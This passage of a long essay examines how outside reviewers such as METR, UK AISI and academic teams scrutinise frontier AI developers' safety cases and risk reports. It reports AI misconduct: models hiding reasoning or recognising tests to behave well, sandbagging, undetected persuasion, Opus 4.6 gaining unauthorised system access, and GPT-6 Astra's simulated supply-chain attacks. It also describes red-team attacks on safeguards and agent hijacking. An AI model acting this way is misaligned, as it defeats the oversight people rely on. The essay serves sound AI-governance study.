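The published list of defeaters has 20 entries, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted in its paper. Several of the others come with a suggested repair, which is sometimes to narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim would make the argument sounder without making the model safer, though it would stop readers from relying on a claim the evidence can't support.

### Three counter-cases

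Barrett and colleagues' three counter-cases are more modest than the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Barrett's team argues that Google DeepMind hadn't justified its claim, and says it was not trying to show that severe harm would occur.

The first counter-case, about the tests, contains six objections, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. One is that Google DeepMind had no evidence to rule out that the model performed below its true ability. Another is that safety-critical industries often demand failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate only by testing a system from the outside. Engineers would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate.

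The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google DeepMind hadn't specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or who could shut it down. The comparison with employees is also weak, because AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone can check, and may all fail in the same way if they are copies of one model. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. This counter-case seems the most damaging of the three, because the first premise depends on oversight working and part of the evidence against it came from the developer.

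No set of tests on a model can replace evidence about the organization that runs it. Results for one version may not hold for the next, so reviewers need to know how the company controls changes. They also need to know whether the safety staff are competent and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure.

### What four person-months could not settle

The reviewers never found out whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also couldn't tell whether missing documents, such as a hazard log, didn't exist or were unpublished. The review contains little about how likely Gemini 2.5 Pro was to cause harm, which someone deciding whether to use it would most want to know.

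Without closer contact with the developer, the reviewers also spent part of their time reconstructing things it could have told them, such as the system's boundaries and the ways it might cause harm. They write that closer contact might have let them quickly reject the case on grounds they found very early and ask for the missing information. Many of their eventual concerns had already appeared in the first individual readings, and the more experienced readers spotted more of them. A short review by experienced people might therefore provide much of the value with a fraction of the effort, and it would be finished sooner. This review appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case.

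Faults found in one safety argument can still help people write the next one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its machines. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case and the review of it. Working out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change the safety argument, the system and even the decision. They point out that real companies in this position can't start from a developer's safety case for the model, because frontier developers don't currently supply one.

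### Claude Mythos 5.1 from the outside

Critics without privileged access can also respond to a single claim soon after a release. In September 2026, outside researchers published a short critique of Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialized expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treated the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, so the dispute was only about the higher threshold.

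The critics agreed with Anthropic that, on the public evidence, the model probably didn't cross the threshold, but they complained that this evidence was thin. Most of it came from the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. As far as the critics knew, Anthropic had also introduced no new automated test for the threshold since May.

The critics suspected that one of the automated tests, on designing RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The critics estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. At the prices they quote, $50 for the tokens and $150–250 an hour for a researcher, the human's time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, before counting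 the processor. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but the suspicion is reasonable given how much a larger token budget improved results in UK AISI's cybersecurity test.

The critics acknowledged that, as outsiders, they couldn't check whether a larger budget would have raised the score. They also couldn't see the unpublished data behind the decision. They objected that Anthropic had not asked a third party to assess the chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomy. But they could establish only that Anthropic had disclosed no such assessment. Anthropic could have settled most of these points by answering a few questions.

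### Who has to prove what

Neither review showed that a model was dangerous, and on one view neither needed to. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and that nobody should assume a model is safe because auditors failed to find a danger. Wrongly approving a model could do enormous and permanent harm, while wrongly refusing one mostly causes delay. Tests may never become good enough to detect every danger. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors, so it makes sense for them to produce the evidence. The essay compares this to drug regulation, and safety engineers already work on the same principle. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

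If developers bear the burden of proof, a reviewer can stop after showing that the argument fails, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 report. But this is a rule for making decisions, and readers can easily mistake the argument's failure for evidence of danger. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange among safety engineers about Leveson's criticisms, one participant objects that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety have many flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that determined reviewers find a serious flaw in the argument for 90% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones. A reader who was 90% confident that a system was safe should then drop only to 89% after learning of such a flaw. The reader would learn more from whether the developer could fix it.

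The rule also requires someone with the power to refuse approval. The FDA has that power, but reviewers such as METR and Barrett's team don't. The essay therefore calls for a government or government-approved body to review the evidence, without claiming that this will probably happen.

Nobody yet knows what evidence would show beyond reasonable doubt that a highly capable model is safe. The essay admits this in a footnote and recommends erring on the side of caution until developers can provide such evidence. That could amount to a ban on the most capable models. People who would welcome a ban should argue for it openly instead of leaving reviewers to impose it by raising one defeater after another.

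### How much doubt is too much

A critic can always raise another doubt, so a developer may fairly complain that no argument could satisfy a determined one. The problem is worse for long arguments because small doubts about each claim compound. If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims and a reader is 95% confident in each, the reader should be only 36% confident that all of them are true. Even with 99% confidence in each, the figure is 82%.

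Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a safety case doesn't have to remove every doubt. Their standard, indefeasibility, requires that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can stay if the developer has identified, examined and consciously accepted them. The confidence required also depends on the stakes, as in aviation, where less critical equipment needs less evidence. They warn that excessive conservatism leads developers to gather unnecessary evidence "just in case" and can even cause good systems to be rejected.

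This gives reviewers a stopping point, but somebody still has to decide which doubts are credible. By this standard, one of the Barrett team's complaints was clearly fair. Google DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own case and maintained that the case would hold in the near future anyway, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. The demand for failure rates of one in a billion is less helpful, since AI developers probably can't come close to showing that with any combination of evidence they now have. Reviewers can avoid some of these disputes by stating what answer would resolve each defeater. That should also make developers less likely to give up, as applicants do in Henry and Ottaviani's theory when the approver can always ask for more.

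### How criticism affects developers

Google DeepMind's detailed safety case gave critics much more to examine than two vague paragraphs would have. Barrett and colleagues praise it as unusually explicit about its structure and its own weaknesses, and commend the company for releasing its tests. They acknowledge that publishing criticism of a safety case could discourage developers from sharing such cases in future.

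The paper gives no example of this happening, and it tries to prevent it by keeping its criticism constructive and tied to evidence. It attributes the gaps it found to the state of the whole field. It also recommends that safety cases list companies as authors, not named employees, because people find criticism uncomfortable. If a developer has good reason to keep something secret, the paper suggests that the developer say so and show the material to trusted reviewers. How readers treat silence matters at least as much. If they assumed the worst about a developer that published nothing, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, the developer would still be better off publishing a detailed case with known faults than no case.

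Safety engineers disagree about whether a finished case should show its authors' doubts. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who holds that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", but add that evaluators may want to know that the developers considered contrary views. Their software can show or hide defeaters that a developer has refuted. For AI, showing refuted defeaters seems better while reviewers have so little access, because half of the defeaters on the Barrett team's list came from Google DeepMind's own paper.

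Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that writing a safety case is likely to harm researchers' thinking before any critic reviews it, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer companies to collect and report evidence about risk. A hostile reviewer may not solve this problem, since people who expect an attack often write more defensively. But Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early proposal for AI safety cases, says that thinking about them improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks, including the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests.

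In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply to Greenblatt from the field of safety engineering. They argue that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because it collects evidence about risk from the start of development until the system is retired. In their view, he is criticizing the bureaucratic imitation that produces "paper safety". They concede a good deal, though, because they find that work on AI safety cases mostly concentrates on deployment and treats a model as safe when its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engineers don't consider a plane safe merely because it didn't crash during testing. The engineers also rely on the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

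## What happens when reviewers help developers produce evidence?

A critic has to work with whatever evidence the developer chose to publish. Cotra would rather have outside reviewers add to that evidence by forming their own hypotheses about loss of control and finding creative ways to test them, as scientists do. Many questions are still open. For example, companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

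Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication would also help rival companies, which face social and legal obstacles to sharing details in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion too, and they have much less to gain from moving fast but would still suffer from a catastrophe.

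This proposal only partly overlaps with constructive review. A constructive reviewer helps support a claim the developer has chosen, while Cotra's investigators look into whatever matters most to the risk. This matters because a developer can accept a lot of help on the questions it likes while more important ones go unexamined.

### Government institutes as technical partners

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has long tried to be both an independent judge and a helper. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes third-party evaluators as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to developers. It says that evaluators' legitimacy as a check often comes from having no conflicts of interest. The institute did not offer to certify any system as safe, because it considered the science too young.

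The AI Security Institute still presents itself as a partner. In its most recent statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to develop best practice with companies and others, and is not seeking to mandate requirements. This best practice could later inform formal standards. One reason for working this way is that risks now emerge while developers are still building their systems, when a test of the finished model would come too late.

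UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They cite a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A reviewer that relies on voluntary access can therefore lose it even when the developer is happy with its work.

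### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models, shows in unusual detail how a developer responds to reviewers' advice. In 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be harmful in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether it reached "High" capability under the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

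OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names three outside reviewers of this method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to METR, OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an existing model it had retrained in the same way. They could also question the paper's authors in an hour-long session.

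OpenAI set narrow limits on METR's advice. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and improve the tests or the attempts to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models | Implemented |
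| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added practice in finding errors in protocols | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computation at test time | Published this for one test | Implemented |
| State the assumed attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Defined the attacker in its paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
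| Give clear criteria for "High" capability and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained its use of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own figures add up to eight, plus the one it considered partly addressed. The counts probably differ because OpenAI includes its criteria among the things it clarified. METR says OpenAI implemented only three of the 11 less urgent recommendations. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

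### What the changes did to the evidence

OpenAI's earlier model o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The case that such models fell short of High in biology therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, and it was weak if ProtocolQA was a poor test.

OpenAI responded partly by adding a second test of the same ability, TroubleshootingBench. It has 156 questions based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score of the 12 experts who took it. Adding the test helped mainly because OpenAI's claim no longer depended on the quirks of a single test. The models also can't have memorised the answers, but this matters less because memorisation would only have made them look more dangerous.

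The extra training data addressed another doubt, that the model might do badly at finding errors only because OpenAI had never trained it to find them. A determined attacker could do that training. OpenAI tried it, and the model still fell short of human experts. A low score is much stronger evidence of inability after a serious attempt to raise it. However, OpenAI might have done this without METR's advice. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say in OpenAI's paper on the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that they chose this data because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind the experts at finding errors.

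Refusals can also make a model look less able than it is. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and improved its knowledge of biology, the model beat the expert baseline. METR wanted separate figures for refusals so that readers would not mistake a score like this zero for ignorance.

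OpenAI's description of the attacker made its claim clearer but not stronger. OpenAI assumed a skilled group that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. METR notes that this leaves out richer actors, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the result for others to build on.

### What the review left out

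Wallace and colleagues say the test results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing it was wise, and METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole, but a reader could easily mistake METR's involvement for an endorsement of the release.

The 14-day limit probably also ruled out some of the most relevant evidence. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, and the direct way to measure this is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. The AI Security Institute says its most intensive tests, which can include such studies, may take several weeks. OpenAI instead compared models' answers with experts' answers. The institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests like these alone.

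The criteria for High capability caused the most trouble. OpenAI first told METR that it decided by a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Readers can therefore see that the model did worse than experts on some tests, but they cannot tell what score would have counted as High.

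Published criteria would also have helped readers judge one of OpenAI's refusals. A reviewer, apparently not METR, recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique signal and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. OpenAI may well have been right to keep the test, but ProtocolQA was also the only one on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so dropping it could have brought OpenAI's models closer to High. As a compromise for the future, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

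METR also removed one passage from its review at OpenAI's request. The passage referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. It came from METR's discussion of the criteria, the point on which METR was least satisfied. METR disclosed the removal and says its conclusions did not change.

### Attack and repair before release

Reviewers can also help improve safeguards. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company strengthened the safeguards after each round, and UK AISI then attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released the products that summer.

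UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI gave the testers advantages that real attackers lack by letting them read the written reasoning of its monitoring models and turning off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal attacks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many moderation flags. This result is more informative than a pass or fail because it gives some idea of how difficult an attack would be and how easily it could be detected.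 OpenAI also began measuring its monitors against UK AISI's collection of attacks. A good score mostly shows resistance to known attacks, so someone has to keep inventing new ones.

Anthropic had similar help from UK AISI and CAISI, which tested several versions of its classifiers before it released models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one universal attack led it to restructure the safeguard, because a patch would not have stopped other attacks of the same type. It doesn't say whether this happened before or after a release. The agencies also pointed out where Anthropic's threat models might need more evidence. That is constructive review in the strictest sense, but Anthropic doesn't say what was missing or whether it filled the gaps.

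Reviewers who help early will not find everything. CAISI had access to ChatGPT Agent before release but found two serious security flaws by probing the product afterwards. At first it thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A reviewer with only a few days might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

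### Skill, time and the wish to know

In each of these cases, the reviewers had something the developer lacked, and sometimes it was something no company could easily acquire. Anthropic says that nuclear weapons experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The agency and the company then began to develop safeguards together.

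OpenAI was willing to retrain a model and build a new test, but not to publish the criteria for High capability that it would use to judge the results. Publishing them required no new experiment and very little time, since OpenAI said it already had thresholds. The company may have wanted to keep room for judgement, which its safety policy allows. Whatever the reason, better technical advice would not have changed its decision.

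The developers in these examples all chose to accept help, so the examples reveal little about a developer that would rather not know what reviewers might find. Such a developer can turn reviewers away, or invite them to work only on questions whose answers it doesn't fear. The companies and institutes also wrote most of the accounts themselves, and they have good reason to publicise collaborations that went well.

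### Can helpers judge the result fairly?

A reviewer who helped shape a test may judge it too kindly. Auditors call this danger self-review. SecureBio tested OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss after supplying the company with a virology test and advising on the retraining method. UK AISI has a stake in the safeguards it helped to repair. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), lists finding vulnerabilities and helping to fix them among its achievements that year. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but the institute is partly praising its own work. Developers can also use such work to support new claims. In the system card for its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites internal and external attack testing and repair as one reason to believe that the model resists misuse better than its predecessors.

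METR may have been slightly lenient in its review of gpt-oss. It had asked OpenAI for figures on extra computation in both biology and cybersecurity. METR noted that OpenAI had provided them for one test but still counted the request as implemented, where a stricter reviewer might have called it partially implemented.

These reviewers have also published unwelcome findings. METR kept pressing OpenAI about its criteria after the paper was published. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. This was awkward for OpenAI, which wanted to show that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company replied with its own comparisons to two newer Chinese models, which SecureBio had not tested. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI found in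 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that helping a developer silences a reviewer, though they don't rule out a subtler bias.

Cotra's response to this kind of worry is that published evidence lets other people judge the reviewer. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. METR's generous mark supports her point. Anyone can see that it was generous, because METR printed what it had asked for next to what OpenAI delivered.

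Her remedy works less well when the evidence is dangerous or secret, and she concedes that reviewers can't publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Detailed reports of holes in a biological safeguard would show attackers how to get past it, so the public has to rely on general descriptions, often written by the company whose safeguard failed.

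In those cases, a second reviewer with access has to check what the public can't. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to embed several evaluation organizations and to let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Their disagreements would be most informative if at least one of the organizations had played no part in designing the test or repairing the safeguard.

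## What did METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports change?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Because the reviewer and the developer stayed the same, readers can follow an objection from one report to the next and see what Anthropic did about it.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. The company considered whether a misaligned model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which people were already using, was very low but not negligible.

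Anthropic examined nine routes to sabotage, including hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange with Anthropic that lasted about ten weeks. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, and samples of test data. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, for instance that no training had quietly reduced an ability that the company's safety thresholds depend on. To catch misstatements, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It was able to interview only one, and noticed no substantial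 inconsistencies.

Part of the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in three models. METR prompted these changes without running a test.

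An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points, but the counts don't show how often it did so with new evidence rather than by narrowing a claim. Some issues in the published review were new, so subtracting the counts doesn't give the number of issues Anthropic addressed.

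The largest remaining disagreement was about deception that requires no written reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive plan would have to work it out in its chain of thought, where monitors would probably notice. METR replied that deception might be "instinctual". A model could learn during training to recognise a test and behave well in it, without writing that down. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour, would then be less reliable than the company claimed.

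Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and the auditors caught the problem. METR found this unsurprising, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The exercise provided little evidence about whether auditors would catch rarer or subtler misbehaviour.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reason would weaken with each new generation of models.

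METR recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. In response, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic didn't publish the estimate and METR couldn't verify it, so readers couldn't do much with the disclosure. METR still considered Anthropic's redactions reasonable. They were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text.

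### Claude Opus 4.6

The second report made almost the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two unredacted versions, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026, and published a separate review of each. METR advises people to read its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the February version, which Anthropic had originally sent. In 2025, METR had published only its view of the final draft, after Anthropic had already fixed many of the faults. Publishing both reviews keeps the original objections public even if the developer answers them in private.

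METR again objected mainly to the alignment assessment. It thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, and that the assessment might therefore miss misaligned behaviour. This worry had been mostly theoretical in the pilot, but METR could now point to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and it suspected there was more. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model could recognise tests.

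At least some of the gaps remained in the revised report. In its review of the March 3 version, METR repeated word for word that additional analysis could improve the report in some places.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This was reasonable evidence in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

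The record of incidents was also incomplete. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, after a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three such incidents in July, but the search missed some transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material to share with METR, and a scan of them revealed the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

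The incident happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use. But nobody identified it in Anthropic's records for about seven months, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. Preparing material for a reviewer uncovered the incident. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

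### The staff survey

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models that automate research and development. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion of very low risk. Its objections were largely to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which it criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

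Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a certain job, and all of them say no. Even if 18% of the whole staff thought it could, there would be about a 5% chance of getting this result. With only 14 answers, that 18% would rise to 19%. Anthropic had in fact counted one missing answer as a negative one, which METR classed as a significant issue. The example suggests that this mistake weakened the evidence less than the small sample did, although it can't have helped readers trust the rest.

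METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen before full automation. AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still do part of the work, and the faster progress could add to the danger. A survey showing that a model can't replace a researcher provides little evidence about this risk.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. In both March and May, METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument. Some of this evidence can't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, because the public can't see what the model can do.

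METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned for the public version and still considered the evidence inadequate. Better wording could correct the miscounted answer, but including more people would require a new survey. METR recommended running larger, more detailed surveys and reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August 2026 and dealt directly with the speed of research. It also describes an updated threshold for automated AI research, meant as an early warning. Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI helped.

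Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now scored so high on its best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer measure the models' capabilities. The post also reports that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

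The public and private versions of the report described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

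The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate but was misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. A reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer might have guessed from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the estimate was close to two, since Anthropic could have made a more reassuring statement if it had been 1.3. But few people read risk reports that way, and only someone with the private version could confirm the guess.

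In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high.

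Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had published their lighter review of the report's misalignment section. After feedback from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and improved part of their method but kept their conclusions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wrote its November review as part of a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. That is about six person-months, 50% more than Barrett's team spent on Google DeepMind's safety case. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

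Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
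| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

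Access to scores for newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The added scores also made it much harder to believe that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

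METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Informal polls at Anthropic supported METR's doubts about staff surveys. On average, employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person who can set up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and most of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

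Mowshowitz also says the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, what METR saw inside the company made it more worried. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The two organizations seem to have disagreed more about how Anthropic had described its situation to the public in August than about what was happening at the company.

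### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one.

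These grounds left open whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July. METR thought they might have, and Anthropic could now accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Cotra had been firmer than her colleagues, and Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

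The timing suggests that METR influenced the decision, but Anthropic had other reasons to make the statement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A company about to sell shares also has to tell investors about important risks. And METR's assessment relied on Anthropic's own data, so the company's leaders could have reached the same conclusion without METR.

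### What readers could not check

When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risks that the company couldn't fully explain in public. In November, readers got METR's highest-level conclusions, which METR was free to share, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

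The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't see the analysis behind this finding, which may be the most worrying in the assessment.

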